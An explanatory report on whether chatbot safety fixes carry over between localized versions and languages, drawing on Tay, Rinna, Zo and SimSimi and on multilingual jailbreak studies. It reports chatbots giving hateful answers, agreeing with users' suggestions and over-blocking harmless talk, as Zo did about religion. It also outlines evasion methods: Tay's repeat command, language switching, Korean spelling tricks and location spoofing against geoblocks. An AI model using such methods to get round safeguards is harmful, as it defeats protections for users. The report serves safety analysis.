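# Whether Chatbot Safety Fixes Carry Over and Last in Versions for Other Countries and Languages

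## What a localized chatbot and a safety fix are

In March 2016 Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay in the United States, took it offline within days and apologized for its "offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Kotaku reported that Rinna, a related Microsoft chatbot, had mostly chatted about anime until users in Japan started asking it about Hitler, within about a day of the news.

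Companies commonly run several versions of a chatbot for different countries and languages. When one version gives a dangerous or abusive answer, the company fixes that version. Whether the fix also works in the other versions depends largely on what the versions have in common and where in the system the company made the fix.

### Localized copies

A localized copy is a version of a chatbot adapted for one country or language. Some adaptations change the underlying system and others change only surface features, so localized copies vary considerably in how much they share with the original.

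The most deeply localized chatbots are separate bots built on a shared framework. Microsoft's XiaoIce, a Chinese social chatbot from 2014, had spread to five countries by 2018 under different names, including Rinna in Japan. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a conversation engine that draws on databases to select topics and replies. The designers gave each region its own persona and filled the topic database from popular forums such as Douban in China and Instagram in the United States. The bots therefore shared their engineering, but much of their content was local. That matters for safety fixes because XiaoIce took 70 percent of its replies from its own past conversations. A Japanese bot can't use a stock of Chinese replies, so deleting an offensive reply from the Chinese bot presumably doesn't change the Japanese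 one.

Current chatbots run on language models. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a developer has tuned on text until the model predicts well what comes next. In local retraining, a local team takes a finished model and continues training it on text or dialogues in its own language. The copy starts with all of the original's weights, and so with whatever the original had learned about declining harmful requests, and the new training then shifts those weights. Often the local team is not part of the original company, which cannot install a safety fix in a copy it does not run. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that users can then modify the model without oversight or control by the first developer.

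The shallowest adaptation uses one model for all languages and keeps nearly everything the same except local settings. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum. OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, the Model Spec, apply in every country. In ChatGPT, localization may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If local law forces an omission, the reply must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. These are statements of policy, and the document doesn't measure whether the Estonian version declines the same requests as the English one. An ordinary chatbot that answers in whatever language the user writes belongs in the same group.

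### Where a fix can sit

A safety fix is a change a company makes to stop a known kind of harmful output. The company can change the model's training, its standing instructions, a filter, or the product's availability.

A fix in training aims to make the chatbot refuse, or decline, harmful requests. A model trained only on web text has no particular tendency to refuse, and it will continue a request for poison as it would any other text. Developers change this mostly by example. They train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, adjusting its weights to make such refusals more probable. Then people rate several possible answers, and the developers adjust the weights again toward the answers people preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers may also attack the model themselves and train it on the requests that got through. Bengio and colleagues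 describe the last two methods and caution that human ratings can be inconsistent or incomplete.

This procedure gives the model a tendency, not a written rule. The tendency is spread over billions of weights, and the developers hope it extends to requests that weren't in the examples. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) notes that most of the examples are in English. The tendency therefore has to extend furthest in a low-resource language, one with little text available for training models, such as Yoruba.

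Standing instructions, also known as the system prompt, are text that the operator places before every conversation. They are much quicker to change than weights. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI traced them to an update that had restored outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company blamed the instructions, not the underlying model, and removed them, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Grok 4 also had a related fault, searching for Musk's posts when users asked about contested political issues, which xAI said it would correct in the model instead.

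A filter is a separate word list or classifier that blocks inputs or outputs, whatever the chatbot's model would have done. Microsoft trained and tested the filter models in its content safety service in eight languages, and it warns customers that quality may vary in others. Newer filters cover 17 or even 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that their multilingual training data rely substantially on machine translation of English examples. Filters, like trained refusals, can also over-block, which means refusing harmless messages because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a word list might block a pupil's question about the Second World War.

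Finally, the company can withdraw the product or one of its features, as Microsoft did with Tay. It can do this everywhere or only for users who appear to be in certain countries, which is called geoblocking. X announced both kinds of restriction together in January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualized images of women and children. DW reported that X stopped all users from having the Grok account edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and geoblocked the generation of such pictures where they are illegal.

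Suppose an American company's chatbot gives a recipe that produces poisonous gas when a user asks for a strong homemade drain cleaner. The company also runs a separate bot in Japan on the same framework. A firm in Kenya has downloaded the company's model and retrained it on Swahili, and users in Portugal get the original model with Portuguese settings. Which of these versions receive the repair depends on where the company makes it, as follows.

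| Place of the fix | Separate bot in Japan | Retrained model in Kenya | Same model in Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Only if the bot runs on the repaired model | Only if the firm starts again from the repaired model | Yes |
| Standing instructions | No, the bot has its own | No, the firm writes its own | Yes, if the fix is in the common text and not in the American settings |
| Filter | Only if messages in Japan pass through the same filter | Only if the firm runs the company's filter | Usually |
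| Availability | Only if the company withdraws this bot as well | No, the copy runs on the firm's machines | Depends on which countries the company selects |

A localized chatbot can receive a fix without benefiting from it. If the filter is a list of American cleaning products, the Portuguese version gets the same list, but a user in Lisbon who names a Portuguese brand still gets the recipe the filter was meant to block.

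### The argument for fixing once

The belief that a fault fixed once is fixed everywhere rests on four premises:

1. The copies share the part that holds the fix.
2. That part recognizes the harmful request in the new language.
3. Later adaptation leaves it intact.
4. The new country wants the same thing refused.

The conclusion follows for a given copy if all four premises hold, but not if any of them is false. Even if each premise held for nine in ten copies, independently of the others, about a third of the copies would lack a suitable working fix.

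The premises have to be checked in different ways. A company can find out whether its own copies share a component by looking at how it built them. It has to test whether that component recognizes a request in Swahili, because nobody can tell from the weights. Technical checks can't establish local agreement, since a fix can carry over completely, work as intended and still be wrong for the place, either because it blocks something people there consider harmless or because it ignores something they consider grave. X's geoblock is based on the assumption that the law differs from country to country.

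A fix carries over if it works in a localized copy or language for which the company did not make it. A fix's durability is how long, and through how many later changes, it keeps working. The premise about later adaptation concerns durability, and the other premises concern carrying over. A fix can have either property without the other. For example, withdrawing a product worldwide affects every copy the company runs, but only until the relaunch. A Japanese word list might work in Japan for ten years without ever helping users in Brazil.

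Local retraining makes the two hard to tell apart. If the Kenyan firm downloaded the model before the fix, its copy never had it, and the firm needs the newer model. If it downloaded the model afterwards, its copy had the fix but may have lost it during retraining, and the firm has to change how it retrains. Users see a chatbot that gives out the recipe in either case.

### How researchers measure a fix

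The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, using 75 harmful requests in English and then in machine translation into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts across the other languages, an attack success rate of 9.3 percent. The English result calls for some caution, because a model that failed on 4 percent of such requests would still have roughly a one in twenty chance of giving no unsafe answers to 75 of them.

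Testing also requires a judge to decide which answers are harmful, and in large tests the judge is usually another language model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They say that the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and that each rate must measure its quantity validly. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. The number of attempts can distort a comparison in the same way, because an attacker who keeps the best of ten tries will score higher than one who gets a single try. The judge can also distort comparisons between languages. If it reads Swahili badly, it can make the chatbot appear to behave differently in English and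 Swahili when it doesn't, or hide a real difference.

Refusal rates and attack success rates should be reported separately because a reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful. A model that barely understands Yoruba, for example, may give a muddled reply of this kind and look safe only because it didn't understand the request. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports both rates for six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

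A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing too much. Neuwinger and colleagues checked for this by pairing harmful requests with versions that replaced only the dangerous term with a harmless one. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave harmful answers to fewer than 1 percent of the harmful requests, but it refused 32 percent of the harmless versions in one test set and 45 percent in the other. These figures probably overstate the excess refusals somewhat, because human reviewers agreed only 65 percent of the time that a harmless version was in fact harmless.

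### Snapshots, before-and-after tests and repeated tests

A snapshot tests one or more models once, as they stand, often in several languages. Neuwinger and colleagues ran a large one in 60 languages. The open model Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful answers to none of one set of requests in the original English, but to 13.7 percent of the translated versions. Llama-3.3-70B's rate was 13.0 percent in English and 5.3 percent in translation, so English is not always the safest language. A snapshot can show that a gap exists, but not whether a fix failed to carry over, wore off or never existed, and its results go out of date quickly. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) concludes that merely translating a harmful request into a low-resource language no longer works well as an attack, and warns that its own results may change because developers keep updating the models.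 News accounts such as Kotaku's on Rinna are the roughest snapshots, because they rely on a handful of exchanges that users chose to post and include no count of the harmless ones.

A before-and-after test measures a model, applies a fix and measures the model again with the same requests, which gives much better evidence about the fix itself. Neuwinger and colleagues also ran this kind of test, giving several open models extra safety training on refusals and harmless answers. The attack success rate of Apertus-8B, a Swiss model, fell from 10.3 to 1.4 percent across the test languages. That of Olmo-3-7B fell from 21.5 to 2.9 percent, but its refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 2.7 to 19.8 percent. Languages absent from the extra training improved nearly as much as those in it. This is encouraging for the premise about recognition, but the training data were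 multilingual, and a company fixing a fault quickly may have only English examples. The test also did not measure whether the fix lasts, because it ended when the training did.

To test whether safety lasts, researchers put the same requests to successive versions of a model. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Safety improved in five families and got worse in four, with the clearest declines in Grok and GPT. The scenarios test agents that carry out tasks, so the results apply only loosely to chatbots that decline requests. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), resistance to matched attacks rose markedly from one model to the next, then fell most of the way back with a minor update. Both studies measure general robustness,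 not whether a particular fix lasts. To follow a single fix, researchers would have to put the same requests to each localized copy before the fix, just after it and after every later update, and few have published such tests.

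## Microsoft's related chatbots in China, Japan and the United States

Microsoft's social chatbots from 2014 to 2018 are the best-documented family of localized copies, so they are a good test of the premise that copies share the part of the system where a fix is made. But the evidence is uneven, consisting of papers by the bots' engineers, Microsoft's public statements, outsiders' reconstructions of one attack, and conversations that reporters and users chose to publish. Apparently nobody sent the same messages to all the bots, or to one bot before and after a fix.

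### What the bots had in common

XiaoIce launched in China in May 2014, and Rinna followed on the Japanese messaging service LINE in July 2015. According to Zhou and colleagues, the August 2016 version added the United States to the list of regions, and the August 2017 version added India and Indonesia. By late 2018, the framework behind XiaoIce also ran Rinna in Japan and Indonesia, Ruuh in India and Zo in the United States, according to *Much more than a chatbot* (Spencer, 2018), an article on a Microsoft news site.

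Tay's relationship to XiaoIce is less clear, because the XiaoIce paper mentions Tay in neither its list of launches nor its text. The evidence for a common framework comes mostly from journalists. SoraNews24's *As Microsoft US's AI chatbot turns racist troll, Japan's won't shut up* (2016) called Rinna "more or less the same" AI as Tay, and BuzzFeed News reported in 2017 that Zo had the same technological backbone as Tay. Microsoft would not tell BuzzFeed how Tay worked. Tay probably shared a good deal with XiaoIce, but outsiders can't tell which parts.

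The framework has three layers. One connects the bot to chat apps, one selects replies, and one holds the databases of past conversations and other text. To answer a message, the engine collects candidate replies from the databases and, in later versions, also from a neural network trained on them. It then scores the candidates and picks one at random from those with high scores.

Zhou and colleagues describe safety measures at two points in this process. Before a reply enters the database, software removes inappropriate content and keeps only replies that fit the bot's persona. If a user's message contains something improper, or the engine finds no good candidate, the bot sends a reply that a person wrote in advance. The designers preferred replies that keep the conversation going, such as a suggestion to talk about something else.

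The same cleaning step could work differently in different countries. Software that detects slurs in Chinese won't necessarily detect them in Japanese, and a reply that fit the chatbot's persona in one region might not fit its persona in another.

The designers of XiaoIce's persona on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, started from the conversations of millions of users. They labeled each user as "desired" or not, depending on whether the conversations contained inappropriate requests, swearing or bullying. Most of the desired users were young women, so the designers made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who is reliable, sympathetic and funny. This is a sensible way to design a companion for people who behave well, but a company learns much less from it about what the other users will do to the bot. A safety fix has to withstand those other users.

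### How users broke Tay

Microsoft prepared for users to abuse Tay. Its *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes extensive filtering, studies with diverse groups of users, and stress tests under varied conditions. The company then put Tay on Twitter to reach many more users, because it expected the bot to improve through conversation.

Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog, reconstructed the attack on Tay from archived threads on the message board 4chan. The first thread about Tay appeared at 11:00 on Wednesday, March 23. For almost six hours, users sent Tay provocations more or less at random, with some funny results but no lasting effect. At about 16:50, one user accidentally discovered an undocumented command, "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever text followed it. Five minutes later, another user posted instructions on 4chan, with proof that the command worked.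 Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after its release, according to Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*.

If this timeline is right, Tay's protections held up fairly well against hours of improvised abuse but failed against one function they didn't cover. Microsoft's explanation is compatible with that. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a particular vulnerability, which it did not name, and wrote that it had made a "critical oversight" despite preparing for many other kinds of abuse.

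The command may not have come from XiaoIce. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* quotes an analysis by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral candidate at George Mason University, who concluded that Tay used ALICE, an open-source collection of hand-written chatbot rules, or something similar. He believed Microsoft had added some rules against trolls but failed to remove an old rule for repeating what users said. Thomas inferred this from Tay's behavior, without access to the code. If he was right, the fault was in a component that XiaoIce and Rinna may never have had, and deleting the rule would have fixed Tay without changing the others.

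Tay began by parroting users but ended up generating offensive posts of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Quartz describes two weaknesses, the repeat function and the way Tay immediately absorbed new information. These need different fixes, because removing the repeat command stops users from dictating posts but doesn't stop the bot from storing what they write and drawing on it later.

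Microsoft's accounts of how well it had prepared differ somewhat. Eric Horvitz, who directed the company's research, gave a less flattering version two years later in Fortune's *Unmasking A.I.'s Bias Problem* (2018). He said his staff quickly found that the team had overlooked basic practices for chatbots. According to Fortune, simpler programs usually had lists of forbidden words, and Tay had no safeguard on the kind of data it would absorb and build on. Both versions could be true if the 2016 filtering covered what Tay posted but not what it learned.

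### Why XiaoIce had not prepared Microsoft for Tay

When Microsoft released Tay in the United States in March 2016, it had already run XiaoIce in China for almost two years, with about 40 million users. If experience with one version of a chatbot helps protect the next, Tay should have been well protected.

Commentators credited Chinese censorship with protecting XiaoIce, but it can't be the whole explanation. Santa Clara University's *Tay and Xiaoice have much to tell us* quotes Peter Bright of Ars Technica, who suggested that tight control of speech, and the caution it teaches users, may have protected the chatbot. This is plausible, and XiaoIce also had political filtering of its own. But Rinna had been running for eight months in Japan, which has no such system of censorship, and had spent several of those months on Twitter without a comparable disaster.

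Chinese and Japanese users were also rude to their bots, although Language Log's *AI for youth* (2016) asked at the time why they "never thought much of messing around" with them. The same month, the engineers who built Rinna published *りんな* ("Rinna"; Wu, Ito and colleagues, 2016), a short paper that lists the 30 phrases users sent the bot most often. The most common was "yeah". Two spellings of "die", used as an insult, together appeared more than half as often as "yeah", and the list also includes crude sexual words. In China, the sorting of users by swearing and bullying implies that XiaoIce received plenty of both.

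So Microsoft had experience of individual abuse in two countries, but it seems to have lacked experience of a group that searched together for a weakness and shared what it found within minutes. Abuse by individuals mostly spoils their own conversations, but when one 4chan user happened on a method that worked, the others adopted it.

XiaoIce also did little to prepare Microsoft for an attack in which users gave the bot orders. Spencer writes that XiaoIce's team deliberately threw away data in which users asked for facts or gave simple orders, because it wanted the bot to have a personality and not to act as an assistant. The makers of a bot that tends to brush off orders have little reason to worry about users ordering it to say something vile. This is a guess about the cause, but it fits the attack better than a general difference in manners does.

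Microsoft could have found warnings in chatbots made elsewhere. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* describes Bot or Not?, a 2014 game in which players guessed whether they were chatting with a person or a program. Its bot also learned from its conversations, and it went wrong after the game became popular on Reddit. The XiaoIce team had used SimSimi, a Korean chatbot that users teach to reply, as a benchmark. The lesson was available, but one group of people had to pass it on to another, and a common codebase doesn't ensure that.

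### Rinna and the questions about Hitler

Taking Tay offline was a quick safety fix, but it did not affect Rinna, which stayed online. Once the news reached Japan, users began testing Rinna on the same subject. According to Kotaku, its early answers were harmless nonsense about green onions. Then a user told it to praise Hitler, and Rinna replied that it loved him. It said yes when others asked whether it respected him or considered him a god, but it also said yes when a user asked whether it hated him.

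The last answer is the most informative because a bot that had learned to admire Hitler should reject the suggestion that it hates him. Rinna accepted both suggestions, which makes it more likely that it agreed with whatever the user proposed. A few published exchanges aren't enough to tell whether it did. That would require different users to ask repeated pairs of opposite questions on different days, as well as neutral questions that don't suggest an answer.

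Rinna's design naturally leads it to agree with users. Wu and colleagues describe a system that searches a store of web conversations for the exchange most similar to the user's message and returns the reply. It ranks candidates by length and by three kinds of information about how well the message and reply match. None of these measures whether the reply is acceptable, and the paper describes no safety filter. Such a system might answer an order to praise Hitler with a reply that someone once gave about a favorite singer.

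Rinna's makers also knew that its opinions were inconsistent. In *一般ユーザとの雑談会話のための AI チャットボット*, a Japanese article on chatbots for casual conversation, 沢田 (Kei Sawada, 2021) concedes that the bot may say it likes something and later say it hates it, because it can't take a long conversation history into account. The problem remained even though its makers had by then replaced the original search method with neural networks.

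The repair depends on which of these faults the bot has. If users have taught it an opinion, the company can delete what it learned and control what it learns next. If it agrees with every suggestion, deleting its memory won't help, because the next user can get the same answer with one message. Every version that selects replies the same way would then probably have the same fault, whatever its language. Tay's repeat command may have been unique to Tay, but all of Microsoft's related chatbots could easily have shared a tendency to agree.

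Banning certain words from a chatbot's replies doesn't help much against agreement either, because a harmless word like "Yes" becomes offensive when the user has asked whether Hitler was a god. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that a simple "Yes" from XiaoIce can be offensive in some contexts. A company that wants to prevent this with simple tools has to check the user's message for the subject and refuse to discuss it at all.

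Kotaku and SoraNews24 gave opposite impressions of Rinna in the same week. On March 25, Kotaku published the bot's exchanges about Hitler. Four days later, SoraNews24 reported that Rinna had remained so civil that some Japanese users suspected a human was operating it, and quoted its complaints about hay fever. Both reports may have been accurate about the messages the journalists saw.

### Zo and its blocked topics

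A few months after Tay's failure, Microsoft released Zo, a second English-language chatbot for American teenagers, and programmed it to avoid politics and religion. Of Microsoft's related chatbots, Zo came closest to a lasting fix for what happened to Tay, although it was a new bot rather than a repaired version of Tay.

The block failed when a BuzzFeed reporter tried Zo in 2017. Zo called the Quran "very violent" in its fourth message, in reply to a question about healthcare, and offered a view on Osama bin Laden's capture after the reporter sent only bin Laden's name. Microsoft replied that such answers were rare and that it had taken action to eliminate them.

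The two lapses probably had different causes, though they look similar. Zo brought up religion in response to a question about healthcare, so a filter on users' messages would not have prevented that answer. Microsoft would have needed to check Zo's replies. The other message included Bin Laden's name, so a filter on messages could have caught it but evidently didn't.

A Quartz reporter who chatted with Zo on and off for more than a year until mid-2018 found the opposite problem. Zo refused to talk about Jews, Arabs, Muslims, the Middle East or well-known American politicians, regardless of context. When the reporter mentioned sometimes being bullied, Zo responded sympathetically and asked what had happened, but when the reporter mentioned being bullied for being Muslim, Zo said it had no interest in discussing religion. If a user persisted, Zo left the conversation.

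This is over-blocking: the chatbot responded with sympathy to the message about bullying, but with a rebuff when the message included the reason. The fix made the chatbot worse for members of the groups Tay had insulted, rather than for the users who had attacked Tay.

The block was also inconsistent. Zo rejected a message saying that a song had played at the user's bar mitzvah, but it chatted about going to church on Sunday. A rule against religion would have blocked both. Quartz noticed that nearly all the blocked subjects matched the abuse aimed at Tay two years earlier, which suggests that Microsoft chose them in response to that abuse. Microsoft declined to explain the treatment of "bar mitzvah".

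Shortly after Quartz asked Microsoft about these answers, Zo began trying to change the subject when the reporter mentioned Jews or Arabs, but it still left the conversation in the end. Its reactions to most of the other subjects stayed the same. This was an informal before-and-after comparison by one person with no fixed set of messages. Microsoft seems to have adjusted some of the terms that the reporter had complained about and left the general method alone. Fortune describes similar piecemeal work in Zo's early months, when Microsoft had to adjust the chatbot repeatedly after separate incidents, including one in which it called Windows "spyware".

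A company would understandably accept some over-blocking right after Tay, because a racist post makes headlines, while a teenager who gets a rude answer about a bar mitzvah usually just stops writing. There were other ways to prevent a second Tay, however. Lauren Kunze, the head of the chatbot-building platform Pandorabots, told Quartz that its bots could remember details within a single conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything a user taught them before other users could encounter it. She said groups from 4chan had tried several times to corrupt Mitsuku, one of the platform's bots, and failed. This kind of rule controls what a bot learns without blocking any subject. It would not prevent a bot from agreeing with users as Rinna did, because that requires no learning.

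Zo's list of blocked topics would also have been a poor fit abroad. Ruuh and the Indonesian Rinna ran on the same framework as Zo, and most Indonesians are Muslim. A block on the word "Muslim" could have carried over without any technical fault and still made the bot useless for many ordinary conversations there. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Spencer reports whether Microsoft used Zo's blocked topics in any other country.

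### Other differences between the bots

Tay and Zo differed in many ways besides the fix, so the fix may not be why only Tay collapsed.

| Bot | Where people used it | Public posts | What it took from users | Known attackers | State control of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce, China | WeChat, QQ, Weibo and others | Possible on Weibo | Past conversations, after cleaning | Abusive individuals | Strict |
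| Rinna, Japan | LINE, and Twitter from late 2015 | On Twitter | Unclear, as accounts differ | Abusive individuals, then users curious after Tay | No comparable system |
| Tay, United States | Twitter and other apps | Yes | New material, almost at once | Organized groups from 4chan and 8chan | No comparable system |
| Zo, United States | Messenger, Kik, Skype, Twitter, GroupMe | Possible on Twitter | Public conversations and some private chats | No organized group, according to Microsoft | No comparable system |

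Ruuh is a fifth case, but Spencer and Fortune do little more than name it. The absence of reported scandals in India could mean that Ruuh was safe, that nobody attacked it, or that nobody wrote about it in English.

The main problem with comparing Zo to Tay is that they faced different attackers. Microsoft told BuzzFeed that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo, which is the kind of attack that brought down Tay. Zo's survival is therefore weak evidence that its blocked topics would have stopped one. Horvitz told Fortune that Microsoft now also released its bots slowly and watched their conversations closely as the audience grew. That caution could have protected Zo even if blocking topics did nothing.

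Public posting also determines which failures become widely known. At the end of 2015 Rinna had about 2.1 million contacts on LINE. Soon after joining Twitter it had 30,000 followers there, less than 1.5% of that number. The Hitler exchanges that became news came from users on Twitter. If Rinna gave similar answers in private chats on LINE, few of them would appear in the public record.

Five uncontrolled cases can disprove a claim that something always happens, but they can't show how often fixes carry over or which of these differences protected a given bot. Rinna shows that the benefit of withdrawing one bot doesn't always carry over to related bots, since it praised Hitler after Microsoft took Tay offline. Tay is weaker evidence that preventive measures don't always carry over. XiaoIce's database had a cleaning step by the time Zhou and colleagues described it in 2018, and Tay apparently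 had no effective control on what it absorbed. But the paper doesn't establish that XiaoIce already had this step in March 2016, so Tay may have lacked a protection that none of the related bots had yet.

In 2020 the team behind Rinna left Microsoft and formed a separate company, rinna Co., which took over the business. After that, Microsoft could no longer simply install a fix in Rinna, even if Rinna still shared code with Microsoft's bots. The new company also moved away from the original framework. It trained a general model on a large body of conversation, then gave it a character's style with only hundreds or thousands of further examples. Deleting a bad reply from the old search index would not by itself stop such a model from composing a similar one.

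Microsoft later tried to build safety work that its products could share. In CTech's *Bird's eye view*, a 2023 interview, Sarah Bird, who led engineering for Microsoft's responsible AI work, called Tay a very important learning experience. Her group had spent years building safety components that each new application could reuse. One example was a 20-page guide to classifying hate speech, which the language model GPT-4 could apply automatically to conversations. Even so, when Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, the bot began declaring its love to users in long conversations. Bird's team studied new examples every day and adjusted the system, including its standing instructions. Microsoft could add a fix to the shared components for several products to use, but it still had to learn of this fault from its users.

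## How users attack localized copies

Microsoft learned about many of its bots' faults from users, only some of whom were looking for them. An attack on a localized copy is a deliberate attempt to make it produce harmful output, either for the attacker's own use or for other people to see. A user who asks an ordinary question and gets an abusive answer has exposed a fault but has not attacked the bot.

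According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the training data that made Luda, a South Korean chatbot, sound natural also gave it a tendency toward discriminatory and hateful language. Ordinary use could expose this fault, and a company can look for others like it by sending the bot typical messages and reading the answers. Attacks are harder to test for because attackers change their methods when a fix stops them, so a good result against last year's attacks may not show that the bot can withstand this year's.

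Users' intentions are rarely clear from conversation logs, so Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) ignored intent when they classified 2.2 million conversations for *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak, the usual term for getting round a chatbot's safeguards, if both the user's and the chatbot's messages scored as toxic. This definition includes conversations in which a user and a chatbot merely swear at each other, and it misses those in which a user politely obtains dangerous information, such as a recipe for poison gas.

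Their main result is still useful with that caveat. The sample had about 104,000 conversations, including some from two hacking events where people tried to break the models. Toxic conversations were hardly more complex than normal ones on measures such as vocabulary and readability. Most people who provoke a chatbot seem to use fairly plain language, and the attacks on localized copies don't require much skill either.

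### Kinds of attack

If a bot learns from its users, an attacker can teach it abusive replies that it later gives to other people. Trained refusals and standing instructions don't prevent this if the bot just looks up what earlier users taught it. An output filter can catch some of these replies, but not ones that are offensive only as the answer to a particular question, such as Rinna's "yes".

Attackers can also repeat something that worked in another country. Japanese users learned from news about Tay which subject to try, and started asking Rinna about Hitler. If the company fixes only the copy in the news, the same attack can still work on others. Repeat attempts can begin within a day, and the company may need longer than that just to find out which of its other copies have the same fault.

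Users can attack a chatbot's ability to recognize harmful requests by changing languages or mixing two in one message. This can evade trained refusals, which developers teach mostly with English examples, and filters that work less well in some languages. But people who speak several languages also mix them for ordinary reasons. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), 42 people chatted with a bot about university and then about culture. Depending on the topic and the model, between 28 and 67 percent of them switched languages at least once. A company that treated switching as a sign of an attack would therefore wrongly block a large share of its multilingual users.

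Local spelling and euphemism mainly evade filters, especially word lists, and some of the tricks depend on the writing system. *Don't be a Fool* (2024) describes how Korean users disguise offensive words. They can insert spaces, symbols or meaningless text, as users might in any language. Unlike English writers, they can also change the parts within a character, because each Korean character combines an initial sound, a middle sound and sometimes a final one. A person still recognizes the insult, but a filter that matches only the original word misses it. Software that undoes common English disguises, such as digits in place of letters, would not reverse these changes.

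Euphemisms are even harder to filter because the substitute is usually an ordinary word. If people in one city call a drug "snow", a filter made elsewhere will miss it, and a filter that blocks "snow" will also block messages about the weather.

Finally, users can make it look as if they are in another country, for example with software that hides their location. This evades a geoblock, such as the one X placed on some of Grok's images, and can give them access to a copy that the company offers only abroad. It does not get around a fix that works the same way everywhere.

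### SimSimi in Thailand, Ireland and Brazil

SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot created in 2002, got into trouble in one country after another because of what users taught it. Any user could enter a word or sentence and teach the bot a reply, which it then gave to other people who typed the same thing. According to its description in Apple's App Store, people have taught the bot every word it says. The copies all learned the same way, but the users of each language supplied most of the content.

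The bot could not chat in Thai when it became popular in Thailand in early 2012. According to Fierce Network, early users taught it to do so quite well within a few weeks, along with politics and profanity. The Nation's *Libel warning over sharp-tongued chat robot* reported that it often made offensive remarks when users mentioned certain names, particularly politicians' names.

Two ministries responded within days. Siam Voices' *Foul-mouthed chat app has Thai Cultural Heralds up in arms* (2012) quotes a culture official who complained about the swearing on February 2, and a minister who said the next day that the program was causing social degeneration. The technology minister warned users that they could be prosecuted for posting libelous remarks, even if the bot had generated them. The government also asked the developer for help, and PRI reported that the company had agreed to accept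 a list of Thai curse words and remove them from the bot.

The list could deal with only part of the complaint. Fierce Network reported that the technology minister had also told the company to stop the bot from insulting a former prime minister, and people can insult a politician without cursing. Users could also teach the bot new insults after the company erased old ones. Nobody seems to have measured how well the list worked. The developer soon gave up on Thai, and SimSimi then answered every Thai sentence with "I have no response".

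This stopped all conversations in Thai, harmless as well as abusive. The complaint had been about what the bot said about certain people, but the fix covered only one language. When Fierce Network's writer asked SimSimi in English about the then prime minister and her brother, the bot still insulted them.

Five years later SimSimi became the most downloaded app in the Republic of Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users*. This time pupils taught the bot insults about their classmates, and anyone who typed in a child's name could read them. TheJournal.ie's *What is SimSimi and how has it been used* explained that it took only a few pupils to make the bot respond to a name with abuse.

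The company already had some tools for this, but they worked for one person at a time. Users could enter their own name in the settings to stop others from teaching the bot about it, according to Webwise, an Irish internet safety service. That helps only children who use the app and know about the setting. TheJournal.ie spoke to a mother who had found "vile" comments about her daughter, although the daughter had never downloaded SimSimi. The company told the mother it would need 15 days to act on her complaint. She could delete some of the replies herself, but beyond a limit each deletion cost a dollar.

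Campaigners against the chatbot app SimSimi collected 5,000 signatures and contacted Facebook, Google and Twitter. One campaigner told the BBC (*Anti-bullying campaigners call for a ban on chatbot app SimSimi*) that the app's maker suspended the service after five days. The Wexford Echo (2017) reported on March 29 that people could still download the app, but that it answered Irish users only with "I do not talk in Ireland for a while" and a quotation, often about being nice to one another.

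SimSimi's Thai fix applied by language, but its Irish suspension applied by country, so children in Northern Ireland could still use the app in English. The BBC's *SimSimi* reported that schools and the police there were warning parents about it. After the Irish suspension, a reporter for IBTimes UK's *What is SimSimi?* typed several first names into the app and got sexual insults in reply. Abuse about a child in Dublin may also have remained visible to users in Belfast, though none of these reports includes a test of this.

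In April 2018 the company suspended SimSimi in Brazil too, after complaints about sexual language, bullying and death threats in an app popular with children. It called the suspension inevitable because of the app's effect on Brazilian society.

Each of these fixes had some effect where it applied, but none of them could have prevented the next scandal. A list of Thai curse words is useless in English, and a bot that has stopped speaking Thai can still learn insults in Portuguese. The fault was that anyone could teach the bot a reply, which it would then send to other users without a reliable check. As far as the reports show, the bot kept learning this way in every country where the company had not switched it off. A company that fixes a shared fault one language at a time finds out where the next fix is needed only after people have been hurt in that language.

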